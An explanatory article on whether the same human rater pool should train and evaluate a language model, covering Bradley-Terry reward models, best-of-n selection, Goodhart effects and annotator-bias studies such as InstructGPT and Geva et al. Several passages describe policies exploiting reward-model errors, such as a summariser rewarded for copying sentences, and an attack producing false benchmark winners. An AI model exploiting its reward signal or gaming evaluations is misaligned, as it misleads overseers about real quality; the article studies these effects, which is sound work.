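# Using separate human raters to train and to evaluate a model

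## Human ratings as training signal and as measurement

Developers of language models collect human judgements to train a model to give the answers people want, then collect new judgements to measure whether the new model is better than the old one. The people who give these judgements are called raters, annotators, labelers or assessors. A rater pool is a group of raters whom a developer has recruited, screened and instructed in the same way for one task. A developer can use the same pool for training and evaluation or a different pool for each, and the choice affects how to interpret a measured improvement.

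OpenAI used the same pool of human raters to train and evaluate InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe hiring about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained the new model on both. The same contractors did the main evaluations, and preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

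Much of that 85% must reflect better answers, since GPT-3 more often missed the task altogether or broke an explicit limit on length. Some of it may instead reflect the contractors' taste in style, because the model had learned from their own choices and would reproduce any habits they happened to like. OpenAI ran a smaller check with held-out raters, who had produced none of the training data, but its headline figures came from the training raters.

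### From ratings to a trained model

Raters contribute to the training of a model like InstructGPT in stages. In the first, a rater reads a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant should give, and the developer trains the model to imitate these demonstrations. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The model learns the content of the answers as well as the writers' habits of length, tone and layout.

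In the next step, the model produces several answers to one prompt and a rater ranks them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one person's ranking of nine answers yields up to 36 training comparisons, all of which reflect that person's taste. Ouyang and colleagues found the pairs within a ranking so strongly correlated that shuffling them into the data as if they were separate observations caused overfitting. To save money, they also had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases, so there was usually no second opinion to balance the first.

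The developer then trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual way to connect that number with human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$, it sets the probability that a rater prefers $A$ at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

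where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts $r$ until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. Only differences matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it at the average score of the contractors' own written answers.

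Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a model of how raters choose. Each option has a hidden utility, which a person perceives with some random error, and the person picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the probability that $A$ looks better than $B$ is exactly the expression above. The model also implies that the other answers on the screen don't affect the odds between $A$ and $B$, which is a strong claim when a rater is ranking nine answers at once.

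The reward $r$ has no index for the rater, so the model treats everyone as sharing one scale of utility and counts every disagreement as error in reading it. Suppose that 70 raters out of 100 always prefer an answer in bullet points and the other 30 always prefer prose. The best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in favor of bullet points. The result would be the same if all 100 raters wavered, each choosing bullet points 70% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens this kind of reward learning to a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for combining different people's interests into one score. Researchers can instead, for example, fit one reward model per rater or add a coefficient for how consistently each rater chooses, but Kaufmann and colleagues find that they more commonly fit a single function to the group's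 average preference.

In the last stage the developer optimises the policy, which is the model that produces the answers. The policy answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

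Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model after training on the demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from $\pi_0$.

The penalty is needed because a reward model only estimates what raters like, and optimising against it exploits its errors. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained an earlier OpenAI system to summarise Reddit posts and varied how hard they optimised. Raters judged the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. A reward model can also exaggerate a mild preference in its training data. The reward models in this study favoured longer summaries more than people did. When raters had edited a summary to be both better and shorter, other people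 chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model chose it only 62.6% of the time.

Developers have since added to this procedure. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert describes training on preferences as one of several components, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Language models now write most of the answers used for imitation. According to Lambert, academic studies get comparable results from synthetic preference data, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

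### From ratings to a reported result

The rater's task in evaluation often looks the same as in training. In a blind comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two or more answers, without knowing which model wrote each, and picks the best. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a model's output to a baseline's, so a win rate of 50% means the two are level.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with a version of GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations, which they chose because it performed near the middle of the models they tested. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against it. In their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues used the Reddit user's own summary as the baseline. Raters preferred the output of their smaller feedback-trained model to that summary in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a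 model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

Raters can also score each answer by itself. InstructGPT's contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer invented facts. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues used four 7-point scales: coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Their larger feedback-trained model received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries. Scales give more detail than direct comparisons about what improved, but they add a source of variation because one person's 5 can be another's 6.

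A win rate is how often raters chose one model's answers over another's, and a reward model predicts how often raters will choose one answer over another. When the same raters are used for training and evaluation, the developer trains the model to raise an estimate of the win rate they will later be used to measure.

### What the two stages can share

Besides raters, training and evaluation can share prompts, recruiting and screening methods, instructions and a rating format. A developer can keep or change each of these independently. Ouyang and colleagues give enough detail to determine which of them InstructGPT's training and evaluation shared.

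| | Training data | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | From customers and contractors | From customers absent from the training data |
| People | About 40 contractors | The same contractors |
| Recruitment and screening | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | The same |
| Instructions | Helpfulness first | Truthfulness and harmlessness first |
| Rating format | Marks from 1 to 7, then a ranking | The same interface |

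OpenAI split the prompts by customer account, so that no customer's requests appeared in both the training and test data. Developers routinely hold out test prompts because a model may do well on examples it was trained on for reasons that do not carry over to new ones. The same reasoning applies to human raters, but developers hold them out less often.

Preparing raters is expensive, which explains much of why researchers use the same people to train and evaluate a model. Stiennon and colleagues put their raters through paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. The raters who helped to train the model were then the people best prepared to judge it. They knew the criteria, whereas careless newcomers would add errors of a different sort. But this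 preparation also makes the raters more alike. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT included a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own rankings, so the contractors it selected tended to share the researchers' view of a good answer.

Instructions to raters can also affect the model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from telling raters to reward admissions of uncertainty. Raters evaluating the model under the same instruction could reward the hedging too. Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether professional raters apply the preferences in their instructions or their own.

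### Disagreement that averages out and preference that does not

Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons; chance agreement would be 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly treats preference labels as judgements made under instructions, time pressure and a particular cultural context, rather than as ground truth. For evaluation, it matters how much of the disagreement is random and how much is systematic, a distinction that *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) traces through more than a decade of work on annotation.

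Random disagreement includes slips, lapses of attention and near-ties, and it occurs even within one person. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with labelling toxic comments online, says that the same rater may label a borderline comment differently the second time. Averaging over more ratings reduces the effect of this variation. If the true win rate is near 50%, the standard error after $n$ independent comparisons is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 comparisons and 0.5 for 10,000.

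A systematic preference shifts ratings in the same direction each time. For example, two models might give equally correct and useful answers, but a pool of raters might pick the new model's answers 55% of the time only because they use more bullet points. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 56%. More ratings from this pool would narrow the interval around 55%, even though neither model's answers are more correct or useful. If another pool does not share this preference, it is pool-specific, and more data from the first pool cannot reveal it.

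Differences in individual taste average out as more raters are added, but not as each rater completes more comparisons. Suppose raters' personal win rates for the new model vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 40 raters, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 1.6 points, however many comparisons each rater completes. An analyst who treats every comparison as an independent observation will report too narrow a confidence interval.

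Agreement rates alone don't show whether raters make independent errors or share a bias. Stiennon and colleagues found that single raters matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and a majority of three matched it 77% of the time. If every label had the same independent 28% chance of being wrong, a majority of three would reach about 81%. The shortfall might mean that the raters shared a bias, but it might equally mean that some comparisons were much harder than others, or that the researchers' labels were unreliable, since researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Statistical models can help when there is information about who the raters are. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping consistent differences between groups, and on synthetic data it recovered the true labels better than ordinary aggregation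 did. However, it can only find differences between groups that are both in the data, and a preference shared by the whole pool produces no disagreement to detect.

It can be unclear whether a systematic preference is a mistake. The feedback-trained summarisers wrote longer summaries than the alternatives, and when Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their models over the human summaries fell by about 5 points, leaving the larger model's summaries preferred roughly 65% of the time. Whether those 5 points were a real gain depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity, which the researchers call an arbitrary decision. The same raters' preferences can also change over time. To check for this, the team included one fixed type of comparison in most batches and found that raters' answers stayed roughly constant.

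A rater pool's systematic preferences can therefore affect a reported result in two ways. They shape the reward that the policy learns to maximise, and if the same pool also evaluates the policy, they favour it again. How much of a measured gain depends on who did the rating, and how can a developer or an outside reader tell?

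## How shared raters inflate a measured improvement

Splitting a rating into parts makes it possible to work out how much of a measured gain depends on who did the rating. Write the rating that pool $P$ gives to an answer $y$ as

$$r_P(y) = q(y) + h(y) + b_P(y) + e$$

where $q$ is the quality the developer wants to measure, $h$ is shared bias, $b_P$ is the pool-specific preference and $e$ is random noise. Suppose the developer wants accurate, useful answers. If nearly everyone gives extra credit for a confident tone, that credit belongs to $h$. If only pool $A$ likes bullet points for their own sake, that liking belongs to $b_A$. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the scores of model judges in a similar way, and puts the variance due to the judge at between 0.34 and 0.95, depending on the model under test.

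The boundary between $h$ and $b_P$ depends on which pools a developer compares. A preference common to American freelancers counts as shared bias when both pools consist of American freelancers, but as pool-specific bias when one pool consists of, say, Kenyan nurses.

### What each pool reports

Let $\Delta$ stand for the average over the trained model's answers minus the average over the baseline's. With enough ratings the noise averages out. Pool $A$ supplied the training data and pool $B$ did not, and the gains they report are

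$$G_A = \Delta q + \Delta h + \Delta b_A \qquad\qquad G_B = \Delta q + \Delta h + \Delta b_B$$

Pool $B$ may share some of $A$'s taste. Write $b_B = \rho\, b_A + u$, where $u$ is the part of $B$'s taste that has nothing to do with $A$'s taste, with quality or with shared bias. Training on $A$'s ratings doesn't push the model towards $u$, so on average $\Delta u$ is zero and $\Delta b_B = \rho\,\Delta b_A$. Subtracting one gain from the other leaves

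$$G_A - G_B = (1 - \rho)\,\Delta b_A$$

$\rho$ is how much $B$'s rating rises, on average, when a feature raises $A$'s rating by one point through taste alone. If $\rho$ is 1, the two pools have the same taste and report the same gain. If $\rho$ is 0, their tastes are unrelated. If $\rho$ is negative, $B$ dislikes what $A$ likes, and the gap is larger than $\Delta b_A$. When the two tastes vary equally, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between them.

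The inflation from training and evaluating with the same pool equals $\Delta b_A$, so the gap between the two pools' measured gains understates it whenever pool $B$ shares some of pool $A$'s taste. The subtraction also cancels $\Delta q$ and $\Delta h$, so the gap can't show how much of the gain was real quality. Even estimating the gap cleanly requires a crossed design, in which both pools rate models trained on each pool's data.

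### An illustration: the best of 16 answers

The variances in this example are invented. A model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a reward model trained on pool $A$'s ratings picks the one it scores highest. Anthropic used this procedure to collect data for an early assistant, most often with 16 answers (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

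The reward model's score is $q + h + b_A$ plus the model's own error. We assume these four parts are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order. The variances add up to 1, so the score follows a standard normal distribution, and the highest of 16 independent draws is 1.766 on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same constant in its model of systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the best-scoring one.

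The next step is to divide 1.766 among the four parts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. For a part $X$ of a total score $S$, both with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

When a total is high, a part that varies a lot is more likely to be the reason. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Applying the rule to each part gives the following division.

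| Part of the score | Variance | Average value in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, $q$ | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Shared bias, $h$ | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Pool $A$'s preference, $b_A$ | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Reward-model error | 0.1 | 0.18 |

A randomly chosen answer averages zero on every row, so the last column is also the gain over a random answer. Quality rises by 0.88. Pool $A$'s raters report a gain of 1.59 because they also respond to the shared bias and to pool $A$'s own preference, though not to the reward model's errors. Raters with unrelated tastes respond only to quality and the shared bias, and report 1.24. Raters from a pool with $\rho = 0.5$ also respond to $A$'s preference, but half as strongly as $A$'s raters do, and report 1.41.

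Pool $A$ therefore overstates the rise in quality by 80%, the half-related pool by 60% and the unrelated pool by 40%. Replacing $A$ with the unrelated pool removes only half of the overstatement. The rest remains because all raters have the same $h$, and the reward model also selected for $h$.

The reward model may look fine. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives the correlation between a goal and its measure from their noise-to-signal ratio. In this example, the noise and the signal have equal variance, so the reward model's score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality.

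Developers usually report win rates. If one unit of rating equals one unit of reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 1.59 between two answers gives a win rate of 83%. The unrelated pool's figure gives 77.5%, and the true difference in quality gives 71%. In practice the win rates would be closer to 50%, because the differences vary from prompt to prompt.

Collecting more ratings from pool $A$ would make the reward model more accurate but would not reduce the inflation. If the reward model had no error, quality would rise by 0.93 instead of 0.88, and same-pool inflation would increase from 0.35 to 0.37 because the selection would follow $A$'s taste more closely.

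A common check on reward models has the same limitation. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Because the researchers split the comparisons rather than the crowdworkers, both reward models could learn the same $h$ and $b_A$, and the gap between their scores reflects only errors they did not share. The researchers warn that the two models might fail in correlated ways.

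### Stronger selection

A developer can select harder by sampling more answers per prompt. Keeping the same variances gives these results:

| Answers sampled | Rise in quality | Pool $A$ reports | Unrelated pool reports | Same-pool inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.59 | 1.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.26 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.92 | 2.27 | 0.65 |

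Inflation triples from the first row to the last, but it is 22% of pool $A$'s reported gain in every row, because each part keeps its share of the variance. The gap between the two pools' win rates, however, is about 5.5 points with 16 answers and only about 4 points with 1,000, because both win rates are close to 100% by then. A small gap between high win rates can therefore correspond to a large difference in ratings.

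This arithmetic applies less obviously to reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found evidence that it does apply, at least roughly. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences and measured the true gain from optimising against them. The gain grew roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the policy's permitted distance from its starting point, whichever was smaller, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. They liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy preferences. Their simulated rater had a single fixed set of preferences, which counted as the truth, so the experiment supports the selection model but does not measure $\Delta b_A$.

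### Where the constant share breaks down

The constant 22% depends on the parts being normal and independent, and real answers can violate this in several ways. One is that quality may reach a limit. An answer to a simple factual question can't become more correct once it is right, but it can still become friendlier or better formatted. Further selection then acts mostly on $h$, $b_A$ and the reward model's errors, so the inflated share grows.

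One part may also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that a large sum of heavy-tailed variables is most likely due to a single extreme value. If pool $A$ is mostly indifferent to style but loves one rare kind of joke, weak selection would seldom find that joke, but strong selection often would. Hu and Tang saw a similar departure from the normal distribution in their data, which a few very bad candidates skewed. When they assumed a normal distribution, their predictions of how much of a winner's measured advantage was real had an average error of 0.064, compared with 0.034 when they used the observed distribution. The normal model also made the measurements look more reliable than they were.

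Quality and pool $A$'s discrepancy may also be correlated. For example, longer answers might contain more useful detail and also get higher scores from pool $A$ than that detail deserves. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the assumption of independence, shows that a positive covariance raises the discrepancy's share of the measured score. With a covariance of 0.1 between $q$ and $b_A$ in the best-of-16 example, quality rises by 0.97 and inflation by 0.48, so the model is better than before and pool $A$ overstates the improvement by more.

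Finally, a heavily optimised policy can produce answers unlike any that raters saw, for which the earlier relation between score and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart and considers it harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. Gao and colleagues observed that true reward rose and then fell as they optimised, a pattern the regressional formula alone can't produce.

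### How a pool's taste enters the model

Ratings can pass on a rater's preference even when nobody mentions it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used language models as judges and found that a judge's scores on invented syllables or numbers moved a student model towards that judge's favourite animal. The transfer disappeared once they removed the part of the reward on which two judges differed. Human raters have more ways to pass on a preference.

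In Anthropic's early data, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the conversations. Bai and colleagues reviewed these people's work, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and kept a selected group on throughout the project. This concentration makes the pool effectively smaller than its headcount. If rater $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the data, and personal tastes vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the standard deviation of the average taste in the data is $s\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. When 20 people supply 80%, that is at least $0.18s$, the same as for 31 equal contributors, however many others supply the rest. For 300 equal contributors, it would be $0.06s$.

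*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) had a similar imbalance, with about 50 of some 300 workers writing around 80% of the attacks on its models. Its main results did not change significantly when reanalyzed to control for prolific workers, so concentration doesn't distort every finding. But the study compared types of model and did not test whether a model had come to suit those 50 people.

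The penalty for departing from the starting point helps preserve the habits that the model learned from raters' sample answers (demonstrations). How much these habits affect the measured improvement depends on the baseline. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 could reflect both the contractors' demonstrations and their rankings, because GPT-3 never imitated the contractors. Most of the effect of demonstrations cancels in InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the version trained only on demonstrations, because both models imitated the same people. The two baselines also differ in quality, so subtracting one win rate from the other would not measure the effect of style.

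**Repeated rounds.** Developers often collect new ratings as the model improves, because a reward model trained on old answers becomes unreliable on new ones. The new ratings correct the reward model's errors, since raters mark down answers that it scored too high. They don't correct $b_A$ if the same people do the rating, because those people still give higher ratings to answers that suit their taste.

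In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used labelers from Scale AI for both training and evaluation, and retrained their reward model 19 times during one run. Their summariser ended up copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. They also preferred the output of an untrained rule that copies the opening three sentences, in 97% and 89% of cases, which suggests that they were rewarding copying itself.

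Some of that reward was deserved, since the researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate. But they also suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick, and they called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who trained it. Without a second pool of labelers, it is impossible to tell whether only these labelers favored copying or whether anyone paid to work fast would.

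Ziegler and colleagues also trained their reward model on the comparisons they used to measure progress, and Bai and colleagues did the same with comparisons between their models. Both teams used each comparison to evaluate a model before using it to train a later one, so they did not test a model on labels it had already learned from. However, the later model would still learn the raters' preferences from those labels, and the same raters would then evaluate it.

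### Choosing models by the pool's votes

A developer usually trains several versions of a model, or saves checkpoints during training, and releases the one that raters like best. This further selection can raise $b_A$ even if no rating from $A$ entered the training data.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each receives 1,000 votes against a common baseline. Random error in each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Suppose also that pool $A$'s taste makes the true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Together, these give a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear about 3.9 points better than average. Dividing this gap in proportion to the two variances attributes 1.5 points to random error and 2.4 to pool $A$'s taste.

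Fresh votes from pool $A$ would remove the 1.5 points due to luck but leave the 2.4 points due to the pool's taste. Votes from an unrelated pool would remove both. Collecting more votes per checkpoint would reduce the luck but select more precisely for the pool's taste. With unlimited votes, the winner would be 3.1 points ahead on taste alone.

Published measurements concern the part of the inflation due to luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared systems of identical true performance and found that choosing the best of $H$ versions and reporting its score on the same data inflates that score roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2\log H}/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the amount of data. When the chosen version was scored on data not used to choose it, the bias was 0.4 points or less. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scored better on a reused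 set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the reused set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These tasks had fixed answers, so no rater's taste was involved.

Repeated reuse can do more damage because developers adapt later models to earlier results. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them on $n$ examples, the worst error grows only as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) contrasts this bound with the much weaker guarantee for adaptive use. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that a simple adaptive strategy can bias the result by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 models and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the two formulas give about 2 and 10 percentage points. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015),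 cross-validation does not solve the problem because the final check still relies on data that guided the earlier steps. Likewise, if pool $A$'s votes were divided into folds, every fold would still reflect $A$'s taste.

Overfitting in ordinary practice seems milder than in these worst cases. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites replications in which the relative progress of image classifiers mostly held up on fresh data, and an analysis of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. Possible explanations are that competing models make similar mistakes and that developers respond mainly to scores that clearly beat the previous record.

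Allouah and Duchi argue that the second protection weakens when an evaluation returns several scores, because many more submissions can then be best at something. Their deliberate attack on four language-model benchmarks produced a false winner in 95% of trials when the attacker could see which submissions were unbeaten across tasks, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new overall records. They leave open how often this happens in normal development. Human evaluations also often return several scores, which gives developers more information about a pool of raters they keep using.

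### When the inflation is zero

Same-pool inflation is zero when $\Delta b_A$ is zero. This happens if the pool has no distinctive taste, or if its taste doesn't favor some of the model's possible answers over others, for example when the only acceptable answer is a number. It also happens, on average, when developers used nothing from pool $A$ to train or choose either model. A particular model may still suit $A$, but only by chance. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) proves more generally that the amount of information a choice takes from the data limits the bias it can introduce.

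The inflation also cancels if both models in a comparison match $A$'s taste equally well. This might hold for two training algorithms run equally far against the same reward model, but it fails when one optimises further than the other. In the illustration, pool $A$ would report a difference of 1.33 between the best of 1,000 answers and the best of 16, while the difference in quality is 0.74. If a developer penalises something the raters like, such as length, $\Delta b_A$ can be negative, in which case the training pool will understate the improvement.

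Equal results from two pools do not rule out an inflated gain, because the gap $(1-\rho)\,\Delta b_A$ is zero if either $\Delta b_A$ is zero or $\rho$ is 1. If a developer recruits both pools through the same vendor and trains them on the same examples, they could agree closely on an inflated gain.

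## Models that learn their annotators

Training on a pool's data produces same-pool inflation only if the model picks up habits particular to that pool. Before OpenAI trained InstructGPT, researchers already had evidence that models do this, mostly from tasks with right or wrong answers. In such tasks, a researcher can compare a model's accuracy on examples from annotators who contributed to its training data with its accuracy on examples from new annotators.

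### When annotators write the examples

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets written by crowdworkers. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to predict which. For OpenBookQA, workers turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question and made up the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions connecting two everyday concepts. Dataset builders often recruit a few good writers and ask each for many examples, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

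This is a problem if a writer has habits that reveal the answer. Suppose one worker tends to make the correct option longer than the others. A model that learns to pick long options will do well on the rest of that worker's questions, even if it has learned no science.

Geva and colleagues checked whether a writer's identity was useful by training BERT-base, a language model Google released in 2018, on each dataset twice. Only one version had a code identifying the writer at the start of every example.

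| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gains on OpenBookQA and MNLI were statistically significant, but the gain on CommonsenseQA was not (p ≈ 0.12). A code identifying the writer contains no science or common sense, so it can help only if different writers' habits give different clues to the right answer.

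Models don't usually get such a code, but they may be able to work out who wrote an example from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify each dataset's five most productive annotators, with everyone else in a sixth category. They measured its performance by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of an annotator's examples that the model found with the share of its guesses that were correct. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA annotator, but below 0.5 for the MNLI annotators.

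The third experiment used annotator-disjoint splits, in which no annotator contributes to both the training and the test data. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out the five most productive annotators one at a time, then five groups of five people who had written little. For comparison, they held out the same number of examples at random. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the random split, in percentage points.

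| Dataset | Each small group held out | Each productive annotator held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 | −13.5, −5.8, −0.9, +3.1, +8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 | −3.8, −2.8, +1.6, +4.2, +7.7 |
| MNLI | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 | −3.0, −2.5, +0.8, +2.9, +4.6 |

OpenBookQA accuracy fell for all five small groups, by 16.7 points on average. Each test had only about 44 to 131 questions. An accuracy near 50% on 44 questions has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the individual figures are imprecise, but chance would be unlikely to produce large drops in all five groups. In the other results, accuracy rose about as often as it fell, and the CommonsenseQA figures for small groups varied so much between repeated runs that they provide little evidence either way.

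### Telling habits from difficulty

A model's accuracy may drop on a new annotator because it is unfamiliar with that person's habits, or only because that person writes hard questions. An annotator who writes easy questions could also hide a real loss from unfamiliarity. To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, Geva and colleagues moved a random 10%, 20% or 30% of a productive annotator's examples from the test data into the training data, and removed the same number of other training examples to keep the set the same size. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining questions should rise if the model had been unfamiliar with the annotator's habits, but change little if the questions were simply hard.

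The model's score rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, including annotators on whose questions it had already done better than on the random split. Those questions were easy, which had hidden the effect of the model's unfamiliarity with the people who wrote them. Some of the rise may have come from subject matter, since an annotator can repeat topics as well as phrasing. Even so, a developer who tested the model on questions from its training annotators would have overestimated how well it answers other people's questions.

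In MNLI, moving examples made almost no difference, so the earlier changes mostly reflected how hard each annotator's sentences were. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because it is larger and its annotators shared the work more evenly. Its most productive annotator wrote 9.6% of the examples, and holding that person out leaves about 364,000 examples from 379 others. Holding out the most productive OpenBookQA annotator leaves about 4,100 from 83 others. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets, and testing the model on examples from new annotators while data is still being collected.

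### When annotators only judge

Geva's annotators wrote the examples, which reveals much more about them than judging someone else's text would. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit about the person who made it. A full ranking of nine answers conveys at most 18.5 bits, and a written paragraph can convey far more. The sample answers that contractors wrote are therefore the part of InstructGPT's training data most like Geva's datasets. When the contractors ranked answers, they ranked text that a model wrote, so a reward model can't recognise the rater from the style of the answer.

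A classifier can become tied to a particular person even when it learns only from that person's judgements. Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, measured this for large document searches such as e-discovery, in which lawyers search a company's electronic records for evidence. An assessor marks example documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest of the collection. But the person whose idea of relevance counts, such as the lawyer in charge of the case, may be someone other than the assessor.

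Webber and Pickens trained some classifiers on the authoritative assessor's judgments and others on a different assessor's, then tested both against the authoritative assessor's judgments. With classifiers trained on the different assessor, a user had to read on average 25% further down the ranked list to find the same number of relevant documents. Performance suffered more when the classifiers had to sort documents into relevant and irrelevant than when they only had to rank them. One likely reason is that a stricter or more lenient assessor shifts the cutoff for relevance without changing the order much. A rater's general strictness also cancels out when they compare answers from two models, so win rates should be less sensitive to it than scores on a fixed scale.

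The 25% figure shows that swapping one competent-looking set of labels for another can noticeably change how useful a model seems to a particular judge. It doesn't measure same-pool inflation, because the search is by definition meant to satisfy the authoritative assessor's view. It also combines differences in opinion with any careless errors by the substitute.

**Senior and junior reviewers.** Vinjumur (2015), in *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, found a weaker effect. The task was to identify emails that a company could withhold from a lawsuit because they contained confidential legal advice. Less expert assessors labelled 6,766 Enron emails, with their attachments, following a senior litigator's instructions. The litigator then ruled on 536 of them, some chosen at random and others because a participating team had appealed or two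 assessors had disagreed.

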